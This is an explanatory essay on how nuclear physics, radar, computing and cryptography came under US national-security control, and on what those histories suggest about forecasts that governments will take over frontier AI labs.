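# How civilian research fields came under national-security control, and what this suggests about frontier AI

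## What it means for a research field to come under security control

Governments have several times brought civilian research under the control of their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The United States made nuclear physics a state secret during the Second World War. Its military also paid for wartime radar and many of the first electronic computers, though much of that knowledge later became public. From the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, tried to restrain university research in cryptography, the science of secret codes, but largely failed. Officials and scholars now argue over which of these precedents fits frontier AI, the most capable general AI models of the day. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear precedent.

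Absorption here means that a state's security bodies gain control over a research field. Those bodies include the armed forces, intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and the offices that direct those laboratories. Much of the current debate uses the word "nationalization" instead, but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the term "can obscure as much as it clarifies". It can be unclear because a government can take over one part of a field and leave the rest alone.

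### Four things to observe

Security control of a research field involves four separate questions: who may publish, who may work in the field, who funds it and sets its direction, and who owns its facilities and materials.

A research field can lose open publication while almost everything else about it stays open. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the National Academy of Sciences, a private society that advises the US government, to set up a body to screen papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Journal editors agreed to send manuscripts there first, and Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* calls the result "total censorship" of American fission research. The physicists went on working in their own universities, on very little public money. Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter at Columbia University, had received $6,000 from the government, about $135,000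 today, according to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* (2024). The state did not yet control publication in 1940. Scientists ran the censorship themselves, after the War Department refused physicists' request to impose it. So it matters who holds a control as well as how tight it is.

A government can tighten control over who works in a field without controlling what researchers publish. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, lists visa limits on Chinese AI researchers among the measures that a general sense of threat has made possible. These limits keep some people out of American laboratories, but they do not require those inside to show their research papers to an agency, and they do not change how the work is funded.

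The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer built at the University of Pennsylvania, a civilian institution. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* judges that the staff there remained primarily academics. Funding the work gave the Army the power to keep it secret, which it did during the war, but it chose to show the machine to the press in February 1946.

Research can also be open under state ownership. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. According to the trade publication OODA Loop, the commission took over the wartime bomb project's plants, laboratories, equipment and personnel, and worked with private companies. The federal government owned one of the commission's laboratories, Brookhaven on Long Island, from its founding in 1947, but a group of universities ran it, and its physicists published much of their basic research in ordinary journals.

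### The tools of control

A government classifies information by formally marking it as secret, with penalties for disclosing it. American officials usually follow written guides rather than judging each document afresh. *New Executive Order*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), counted more than two thousand of these guides when President Obama revised the secrecy rules in 2009. Information about nuclear weapons has its own legal category, Restricted Data, and under the "born secret" doctrine it is secret even if no official has marked it.

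A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, given after a background check. Even with a clearance, a worker receives only the information that their own task requires, a practice called compartmentalization. Many operators at the wartime uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, watched dials for months without knowing what the plant made. Compartmentalization limits what any one spy can steal, but also what colleagues can correct in each other's work. According to Hatz, the AI governance researchers Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside an organization.

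The remaining tools can apply to people who have never worked for the government. An export control requires a licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreigners. In the United States, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office can count as an export. A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application, even if the inventor worked privately and with private money. The legal limits on these powers differ considerably from tool to tool.

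Prepublication review means submitting a paper to an agency before it appears. It can be voluntary or required, though an author who may formally refuse can still have strong reasons to accept. Breit's committee was an early, voluntary form. Frontier AI now has a similar process for models. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, the US government asks developers to share certain new models with it up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order describes the sharing as voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the resulting system as de facto licensing. In October, the government had still not published the framework that governs it.

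### How a frontier lab differs from a university department

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time. They are funded by investors and sales, whereas university departments depend on grants and student fees. Academics build careers by publishing, but frontier labs keep many of their methods as trade secrets. A lab's most valuable possession is a set of model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, a practice called open weights.

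The sums differ just as much. Fermi's $6,000 is tiny beside the estimated $780 million for the hardware behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* cites that estimate and notes that training computation was growing about fourfold a year. Hatz writes that among the differences scholars raise most consistently is that private industry dominates AI, whereas the state controlled nuclear technology from early on.

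Security control of frontier AI would start from a different point than it did in physics. The physicists of 1939 had to give up open publication, which many of them regarded as part of science itself. Frontier labs have already given up much of it for commercial reasons, so secrecy about methods would be a smaller sacrifice for them. A ban on selling the finished model would be a much larger one, and physics departments never faced it because they had no such product to sell.

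### The four cases in time

| Date | Field | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1938 | Nuclear physics | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| June 1940 | Nuclear physics | American scientists begin to organize censorship of fission papers |
| Autumn 1940 | Radar | Britain gives the United States its best microwave source, and the Radiation Laboratory opens at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
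| December 1941 | Nuclear physics | The US government launches a full-scale bomb effort |
| June 1943 | Computing | The US Army signs a contract for ENIAC |
| July 1945 | Nuclear physics | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |
| December 1945 | Radar | The Radiation Laboratory closes |
| February 1946 | Computing | The Army presents ENIAC to the public |
| August 1946 | Nuclear physics | The Atomic Energy Act creates the commission and the category of Restricted Data |
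| November 1976 | Cryptography | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publish a way to agree on a secret key over an open line |
| 1981 | Cryptography | A study group recommends voluntary review of cryptography papers by the NSA |
| January 2000 | Cryptography | The United States loosens its export rules for encryption |

The pace varied widely between fields. Fission papers disappeared from American journals within about two years of the discovery, and the atomic bomb followed five years after that. The public dispute over cryptography lasted more than two decades.

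Three predictions about AI's future are based on these histories. The first is that the state will take over frontier AI and run it as a secret project, as it did with nuclear physics. The second is that attempts at control will fail, as they largely did in cryptography, because the knowledge spreads too quickly for rules to contain it. The third is that government contracts will bring the companies into security work while they remain privately owned, as happened with wartime radar.

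These are forecasts, and people who share one may disagree about whether to welcome it. Aschenbrenner, who expects a government project by 2027 or 2028, calls the claim descriptive rather than normative. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that both state ownership and state shareholdings would damage innovation and free speech. That argument is about what the government should do, so it could be right even if the takeover happens.

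### How an issue becomes a security matter

Before a government uses its strongest tools on a research field, somebody has to persuade it that the field is dangerous enough. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, the leading figures of the Copenhagen School of security studies, named this step securitization. Once an issue is seen as a threat to survival, a government can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

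According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), securitization begins when a person or group, usually one with authority, declares that something of value, most often the state, faces destruction. This declaration is called a "securitizing move." It becomes securitization only if an audience accepts it, and that audience may be the public or a small circle of officials. The size of the danger does not determine whether an audience accepts the claim. Traffic kills far more people than terrorism does, but since 2001 terrorism has been the justification for mass surveillance and war.

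In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argues that when a state calls a development a security problem, it claims a special right to block it by whatever means are necessary. Those in power can use the label to gain control over an issue, but they can also fail. Wæver interprets the collapse of the Eastern European regimes in 1989 as such a failure, in which nobody in the ruling circles was willing to issue the usual call to order.

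The early history of fission only partly fits the theory. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist without high office, pressed for secrecy while better-known colleagues resisted. Maurer remarks that the relative obscurity of Szilard and an ally did not help. The theory predicts this difficulty. But in Wæver's account officials seek control, whereas here scientists raised the alarm and the War Department declined the job of censor.

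AI has been moving along the same path, with officials playing a more active part. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". A presidential memo reported the same month instructed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). *High vs. Low AGI* predicts that claims of a security threat succeed most easily when the threat is abstract and people have no direct experience of it. By that reasoning, a warning about future superhuman weapons should meet less resistance than a warning about the chatbots voters use at work.

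Agreeing that AI is a security matter does not settle what the government will do about it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that securitization theory is good at explaining why AI reached the security agenda but much weaker at explaining how institutions then act. The four questions about publication, staff, money and ownership are meant to cover how institutions act.

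### Why four cases cannot yield a law

Four histories are too few to isolate the factor that separates nuclear physics from cryptography and use it to predict AI's future. The political scientist Arend Lijphart, in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, calls generalizing from relatively few cases the principal difficulty of comparison. Collier, in *The Comparative Method*, describes the same problem as having more rival explanations than cases. Nuclear physics had scarce materials, state money, a wartime emergency, a special statute and a weapon of unprecedented power. Academic cryptography in the 1970s had none of these to a comparable degree. Any one of these differences, or any combination of them, fits the two outcomes equally well.

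Choosing cases by their results makes things worse. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested a popular claim that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied five fast growers, among them South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, and found repression in all of them. The relationship disappeared when Geddes added the slow growers, which had repressed labour just as often. Repression then explained about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative.

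The four research fields avoid the crudest form of this error because their outcomes differ. But they are famous partly because the state became so involved in them, and few historians have studied the fields that the military looked at briefly and left alone. Geddes found that sampling only East Asia also made repression look useful, because growth there was unusually high. A mostly American sample may mislead in a similar way, since the United States combines a very large military budget with unusually strong protection for speech. Drawing cases at random would not help much either. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn of serious problems with very small random samples.

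*Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* takes a wider sample of important innovations from 1880 to 2023 and counts those in which the US government could make at least half of the important decisions on development and deployment. The total is 7.7 out of 27.5, or 28 percent, because inventions with several developers, such as the computer, are counted as fractions. The share was 35 percent during the world wars and the Cold War and 19 percent at other times. It was 38 percent for the most expensive projects, which frontier AI resembles, but that is only three projects out of eight, so reclassifying one would change the share to 25 or 50 percent. The list also leaves out obvious candidates such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and the paper's author calls the results exploratory.

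Close study of a few cases can still show, step by step, how control came about, which a percentage cannot. It can also refute a sweeping claim with a single counterexample. For example, the history of cryptography disproves the claim that governments always seize a technology once they consider it important to national security.

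## The view that frontier AI will be taken over as nuclear physics was

Nuclear physics is the only one of the four fields in which the American state came to control publication, staff, money and facilities together. People who expect or want the same for frontier AI usually talk of a new Manhattan Project, after the Army program that built the atomic bomb. Some forecast that the federal government will take control of the leading labs, while others recommend that it should. The arrangements they mean by the phrase range from ordinary defense contracts to confiscation.

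### Forecasts and proposals

The fullest forecast is still Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay in Situational Awareness. He believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will decide wars, so that a lead of a few months could settle a conflict. He thinks officials will ignore this for a while and then react suddenly, as the United States did in March 2020, when it went within weeks from playing down Covid to closing the country and spending trillions of dollars. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as a model breaking into critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated an American lab. He expects officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they need a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every mental task. The few hundred researchers at the core of the work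 would move to a secure site by 2028 at the latest.

Most of his reasons concern what a private company cannot do. He argues that a startup cannot protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service without vetting and monitoring that only a state can provide, and that competing labs would struggle to slow down together if a new model looked dangerous. He also thinks it absurd to leave a chief executive or a nonprofit board in command of what would be the country's most powerful weapon.

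The takeover he describes is looser than the name suggests. The labs might merge more or less voluntarily, form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. In a footnote he concedes that this would be far more private than any earlier program for weapons of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but never hold an assembled one. This looseness makes his forecast hard to score. If close supervision under a defense contract counts as "The Project", his forecast is much the same as that of people who expect contracts to bring the labs closer to the government. It differs from theirs in predicting a merger and a secure site. At the end of 2026 the leading labs are still separate companies and compete fiercely, and the June 2026 order on sharing new models with the government falls well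 short of either step.

Aschenbrenner calls his claim descriptive, but he also argues for what he predicts. He describes the government project as the only sane option, and because he thinks it is coming anyway, he would rather it start before spies steal the weights. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads this as a call for the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. Dubach's reading fits the essay's tone better than its comparison with Boeing.

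The *2024 Report to Congress* from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI but does not predict one. The recommendation is first on the report's list, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress for authority and money for long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also asked for a "DX" rating for what those companies need, which would oblige suppliers to fill the companies' orders ahead of almost all others. Both measures would leave the labs in private hands, and the recommendation includes no central laboratory or secrecy rules, so the commissioners seem to have chosen the name to evoke the original project's urgency and budget.

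The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, called the commission's evidence for such a race "threadbare". The politics at the time also favored spending over control. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners three months later and described a bipartisan appetite for beating China but very little appetite for regulating AI.

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers the security agencies, wants the state to seize the AI companies outright. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. As evidence he cites a draft bill that Anthropic supports, under which, on his reading, regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He also cites the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts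 the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, because France had paid owners heavily when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. He replied three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing industry in the national interest, to take over the companies.

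The act may not be enough to seize the companies, because its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953 and the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes. Using a defense law also poses a political problem, since it could easily hand the companies' models to the security agencies Ackerman distrusts. He objects to AI partly because it is "embedding itself within the Security State", and an earlier Forever Wars piece, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, treated Pentagon contracts with four AI companies as a step in that direction.

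In early 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use the same law against the company, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said soon afterwards that nationalization did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", though he wanted a close partnership between governments and the labs.

### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's answer

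In nuclear physics, a few scientists wanted secrecy long before the government did. Weart reconstructed the episode from their letters and telegrams in *Scientists with a secret*.

Leo Szilard had worried about a nuclear bomb since 1933, when he first imagined a chain reaction, in which each atomic reaction releases particles that set off more. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He also took out a patent and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

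News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. The danger now depended on whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons, the uncharged particles in the nucleus, to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep the work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming it would happen. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who led the only other team doing the same experiment, that a cable might follow if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

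Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing, and they mailed their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with a majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

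Szilard's friends spent about the next two weeks arranging a private agreement. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish the date of a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr joined, though he doubted that truly important results could be kept secret from military experts. A group in Washington that had been working on fission neutrons promised to withhold its future papers.

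Joliot refused to withhold his team's results. He believed in the international fellowship of science, and he expected that if his team held back, others would publish first and it could lose funding for research on nuclear power. He did not see how manuscripts passing among four countries could be kept out of Germany and the Soviet Union. The plan also did not look serious in Paris, because it appeared to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group and Paris had heard nothing from Fermi or Bohr. In addition, an American press release had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced the key result.

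His team's next paper appeared on April 22 and put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German physicists wrote to their education ministry and war office. Szilard had persuaded most of the people he needed, but the plan failed because one team refused.

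### Scientists censor themselves

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard hoped that the US government's new uranium committee would act, but at a meeting in late April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they felt necessary. Szilard had proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing, since those without a reputation would be sacrificing more.

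For a while Szilard tried to hold back publications one at a time. He withheld his own calculations for a reactor and talked a graduate student into holding back a thesis. He then asked Fermi to suppress a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep the figure secret. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay it. Then on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who described the first step toward that element without noticing what it meant for fission.

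Protests from as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, who was already writing to journal editors about a system of review. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's 1945 official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes how the system worked. An editor with a doubtful paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a small subcommittee and then told the editor whether to print it. A parent committee did the same for any field of possible military interest. Authors could expect withheld papers to be published later with their original dates. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to around the start of June. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such system, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis."

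Weart says that physicists ran this voluntary scheme with no government participation. That is nearly right, but Smyth lists Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, as a member of the subcommittee. The scheme succeeded where the 1939 attempt had failed. By June 1940 France was collapsing, and the physicists needed agreement only among Americans.

### From university contracts to Army command

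For about the first eighteen months, censorship of fission research brought little state money or direction. In June 1940 President Roosevelt set up the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a civilian-led body for war research, and put the uranium committee under it. The NDRC signed its first fission contract that November, giving Columbia $40,000. A year later it had approved sixteen fission projects at universities, companies and government laboratories, worth about $300,000 in all, while the radar laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million dollars.

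Reviews by the National Academy of Sciences and encouraging news from Britain changed that during 1941. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's war research, took the question to Roosevelt, who limited discussion of general policy to himself and five others. The government decided to enlarge the program just before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Roosevelt brought in the Army Corps of Engineers in 1942, and General Leslie Groves took charge in September. By the following spring the Army had also taken over the research contracts. Universities and companies still ran most of the sites. The University of California operated the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and the chemical firm DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. But the Army decided who could enter the sites and what each person could know.

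Groves later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Scientists at one site generally needed permission to discuss their work with those at another. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, won a partial exception and held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could hear about the whole problem. At Oak Ridge, the rule put staff in danger because they were storing enriched uranium in solution without knowing that water slows neutrons and so reduces the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction. When Los Alamos found out, Oppenheimer insisted that the plant's staff had to know the physics to work safely, and the laboratory sent the physicist Richard Feynman to explain it. Szilard, the first to want secrecy, came to believe that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb.

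Breit's committee still existed in name in June 1945 but had almost nothing to read. The Smyth Report explains that most physicists had gone into war work, so few were writing papers that needed review. Because the government already controlled the physicists' work, it had little need to control the journals.

Scientists imposed secrecy first, government money followed slowly, and the Army took command about two and a half years after the first censorship. This order matters for the AI forecast. Groves also built most of his plants from nothing, whereas a government that took over a frontier lab today would acquire a working company. The history of nuclear physics offers no example of how such a takeover would go.

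### The fight over the Atomic Energy Act

The Army's authority over the project depended on the war. In October 1945 President Truman asked Congress for permanent rules, conceding that limits on scientific communication "may seem drastic and far-reaching" (quoted in Wellerstein, 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*). War Department lawyers had already drafted a bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced. The May-Johnson bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission, and military officers could have served as commissioners or as the administrator. People who broke its security rules could have been imprisoned for up to ten years. May's committee planned to finish its hearings in one day.

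Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill, but Szilard and many of the project's younger scientists went to Washington to stop it. The group that became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". It said Soviet physicists could discover the same facts about nature, so secrecy would slow them only slightly while seriously harming American science.

Truman's support for the bill faded. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that called for a full-time civilian commission and a freer flow of basic science. Then, in February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and McMahon's colleagues rewrote much of his text. They added a committee through which the armed forces could monitor the commission, and they changed a section on disseminating information into one on controlling it. That section created a category called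 Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the government had released them. The worst offenses carried the death penalty.

The scientists won civilian control but lost much of what they wanted on secrecy. The state still had a monopoly under civilian control, since the new commission owned the fissionable material as well as the wartime plants. The act also gave the commission contradictory orders. The Los Alamos physicist John Manley noted in *Physics Today* in November 1950 that the commission had to encourage the free exchange of ideas "essential to scientific progress" but was forbidden to exchange information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy.

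### The Pennsylvania physicists

While Congress argued, nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to show that the secret of the bomb could not be kept. They had worked on radar during the war, so they had signed no secrecy agreements about the bomb. In the fall of 1945 they gave one another seminars on bomb physics, using prewar papers and the Smyth Report, which the government had issued three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. None of them was an expert in the subject he or she presented, and Wellerstein explains that this was the point. They turned their notes into a book.

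Chapter 11 contained a short passage on implosion, which means squeezing a core of nuclear material until it is dense enough to explode. Officials regarded even the word "implosion" as secret. The Smyth Report had described only a cruder method, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another. The passage set out the design of the Nagasaki bomb in simple form, though its writers did not know this.

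The publisher's reviewers warned that parts of the book by William Stephens's group were probably classified. The group denounced censorship at a press conference, then agreed to send the manuscript to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, who now ran Los Alamos, advised the Department to say only that the book did not concern project work, because marking the secret passages for deletion would tell uncleared people which of their guesses were right. Groves still wanted the bomb design removed. One of his officials accused the group of having seen secret reports. Stephens answered that "implosion" was in the dictionary and that their figure for plutonium production came from a remark by Bohr in the *New York Times*.

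They dropped the section in 1946, but their troubles went on for two more years. The new Atomic Energy Commission wanted to recover all 30 or 40 copies of the original manuscript, and an FBI agent asked Stephens to list from memory who had them. Stephens first wanted to know what would happen to those people. The book came out in late 1948 with its last chapter cut short, and apparently nobody reviewed it. One of the former students had to defend his part in the book at a security clearance hearing.

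The nine had proved that outsiders could work out a central secret of the bomb within months. The government suppressed their result without going to court, even though it had no settled legal power over people who had never worked for it. No court tested that power until 1979, and Wellerstein doubts that the Pennsylvania group would have won if they had refused to cooperate in 1946. The case challenges the argument that frontier AI cannot go secret because outsiders would rediscover it, since these outsiders did rediscover the secret and then kept quiet about it.

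### What "entire areas of physics" amounted to

A more extreme version of this history has circulated in Silicon Valley since December 2024. In The Free Press interview *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, the investor Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss what he had heard in meetings with Biden administration officials. He said they told him that the government "classified entire areas of physics" during the Cold War, that those branches stopped advancing, and that it could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that the meetings, held in May 2024, were a key reason he endorsed Donald Trump.

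His business partner, Ben Horowitz, remembers something milder. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he recalls telling a White House official that AI is math and that regulating models would mean outlawing math. By Horowitz's account, the official replied that the government could do that and had done so with nuclear physics in the 1940s, and that some of the material was still classified. Horowitz does not name the official and says he does not know what the material was. He wonders whether secrecy hid an idea that researchers in fundamental physics have needed ever since.

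The remark Horowitz reports is roughly right as history, but the stronger version does not fit the record of what the government released after the war. In November 1945 Groves asked seven senior scientists, under the physicist Richard Tolman, what to declassify. Within about two weeks, they reported that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country disastrously over perhaps twenty. They wanted to immediately release medical research, elementary reactor theory and most of the chemistry and metallurgy of the bomb materials. The release of production details and the theory of weapon efficiency would depend on international events, and weapon designs and stockpile figures would stay secret until the threat of atomic war had receded.

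Practice was stricter than the committee had wanted. The Atomic Energy Commission did not formally recognize until September 1948 that some research in its field could be open from the start, including the nuclear physics of most elements lighter than thorium. Manley, who had reviewed papers for release and written others that went through review, blamed a "postwar fear psychosis". In 1950 he complained that considerable parts of several sciences, including mathematics, were advancing in legally imposed secrecy. A general article by someone inside the program might have to pass through a dozen offices and end up with the president. Manley's account is the best contemporary support for what Andreessen says he heard, but Manley also reported that the commission had declassified 1,250 papers in 1949 alone.

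| Subject | Treatment after 1945 |
| --- | --- |
| General account of the bomb project | The government published the Smyth Report in August 1945 |
| Fission papers that authors had withheld | Journals printed a number of them in 1946, Turner's among them |
| Nuclear physics of most lighter elements | Largely open in universities; formally unclassified at the commission's laboratories from 1948 |
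| Implosion as an idea | Secret until 1951, when the government released it as evidence for the Rosenberg spy trial |
| Nuclear reactors | Much of the technology stayed secret until the mid-1950s, when Congress let private companies in and governments traded data at a conference in Geneva |
| Controlled fusion | Secret from the start of the American program in the early 1950s until 1958 |
| Detailed weapon design | Still secret |

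Fusion comes closest to being an entire area of physics that was made secret. American researchers worked on it in secret for most of a decade and still made progress. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, are another possible example. Researchers published on them fairly freely until 1960, when the United States classified the subject and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same. But centrifuges were a technology for making bomb material, and the subject was much narrower than a branch of physics.

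University nuclear physics stayed open and did well. Maria Goeppert Mayer, who worked part-time at the commission's Argonne laboratory, published the shell model of the nucleus in the *Physical Review* in 1949 and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. Physicists at Berkeley announced the antiproton in the same journal in 1955, using an accelerator the commission had paid for. Horowitz believes that fundamental physics has slowed since then. If so, classification is an unlikely cause, because most of the field was never secret.

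Tolman's committee also favored releasing anything that outsiders already largely knew or could easily work out. By those tests, a government would have no reason to classify the published mathematics of machine learning. It would have a much better case for classifying model weights and the unpublished methods labs use to train them, which resemble the production data the committee wanted to protect. An official who threatened to classify "the math" would have been going against the committee's 1945 advice.

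### Whether the analogy holds

The nuclear comparison is common well beyond forecasts of a takeover. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) calls it ubiquitous in government rhetoric and notes that in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Reformers also draw on nuclear history when they propose an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Gibbons thinks the analogy is misdirecting policy, and she wants the government to have space and time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

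Part of her argument is that nuclear weapons and AI models cause harm differently. A president who orders a nuclear strike kills people directly and within the hour. If a company releases a model, any harm comes later and through other people, who might use it to attack infrastructure or develop a biological weapon. Nuclear weapons have no counterpart to this public release. A secret project could therefore protect the newest model while doing nothing about those already released to the public.

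Defenders of the forecast can reply that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, and that the state took the military ones first. Aschenbrenner points to Boeing, which built bombers for the Air Force before it used the technology in the 707 airliner. He expects AI to follow the same path, with the military taking priority for a period and private applications coming afterwards. But the public has already been using AI models for years, so to put military uses first, the government would have to restrict or withdraw products that businesses already depend on.

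Gibbons finds the analogy useful on one point, the danger of giving a single person enormous power. The American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and the head of a frontier lab can decide to release a model that might harm millions. Aschenbrenner shares this worry about chief executives and concludes that the state must take over. Yet the chain of command he admires also ends with one person. Gibbons cites polling in which most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some members of Congress have tried to limit it. Moving control of AI from a company to the White House would make that control more accountable to voters, but not much more widely shared.

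A frequent objection, recorded in Hatz's October 2025 review, is that AI is in private hands. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, says that "the cat is out of the bag" for governments that hope to monopolize the technology, because the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector. As his title shows, he does not oppose a government role. The wartime record counts against part of this objection. In 1940 the knowledge of fission was also outside the government, and Groves relied on universities and private firms to the end. This did not prevent state control, and contracts like DuPont's are similar to what Aschenbrenner has in mind. It is harder to answer the point that today's companies have a business to lose and the means to resist.

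Timing is also a weakness of the forecast. The Army took over fission research during a world war, against an enemy known to be studying uranium. The United States and China are rivals at peace, and critics have disputed the evidence that China is racing for AGI. Aschenbrenner would answer that a bad enough scare can lead a government to act as drastically as it would in a war, as Covid did in 2020. That is possible, but most of the 2020 measures were temporary, and they did not put a whole industry under military direction.

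Even if these objections are right, the forecast could come true, because the outcome depends, as with any securitizing move, on whether people in power accept the comparison. Enough of them already make it for the forecast to deserve attention. So far they have invoked the Manhattan Project mainly to call for speed and spending. The commission that asked Congress for such a project wanted contracts and priority in the supply chain, which is closer to how the wartime government dealt with radar than with nuclear physics.

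## The view that control will fail as it did with cryptography

From the mid-1970s until 2000, the American government tried to limit what universities and companies could do with strong encryption. It failed to stop researchers from publishing, and in January 2000 it dropped most of its export limits. Many people in computer security remember this as a clear defeat for the state, and some expect attempts to control frontier AI to end the same way.

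### Mathematics, talent and trade

In ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, a security professional who lived through the cryptography dispute argues that "you can't create export controls on mathematics", especially when researchers publish their results and competitors can rebuild them. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian made a similar argument in December 2026, after news that the NSA might require security clearances for AI research on codebreaking. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expected foreign companies to do any work that Americans could not.

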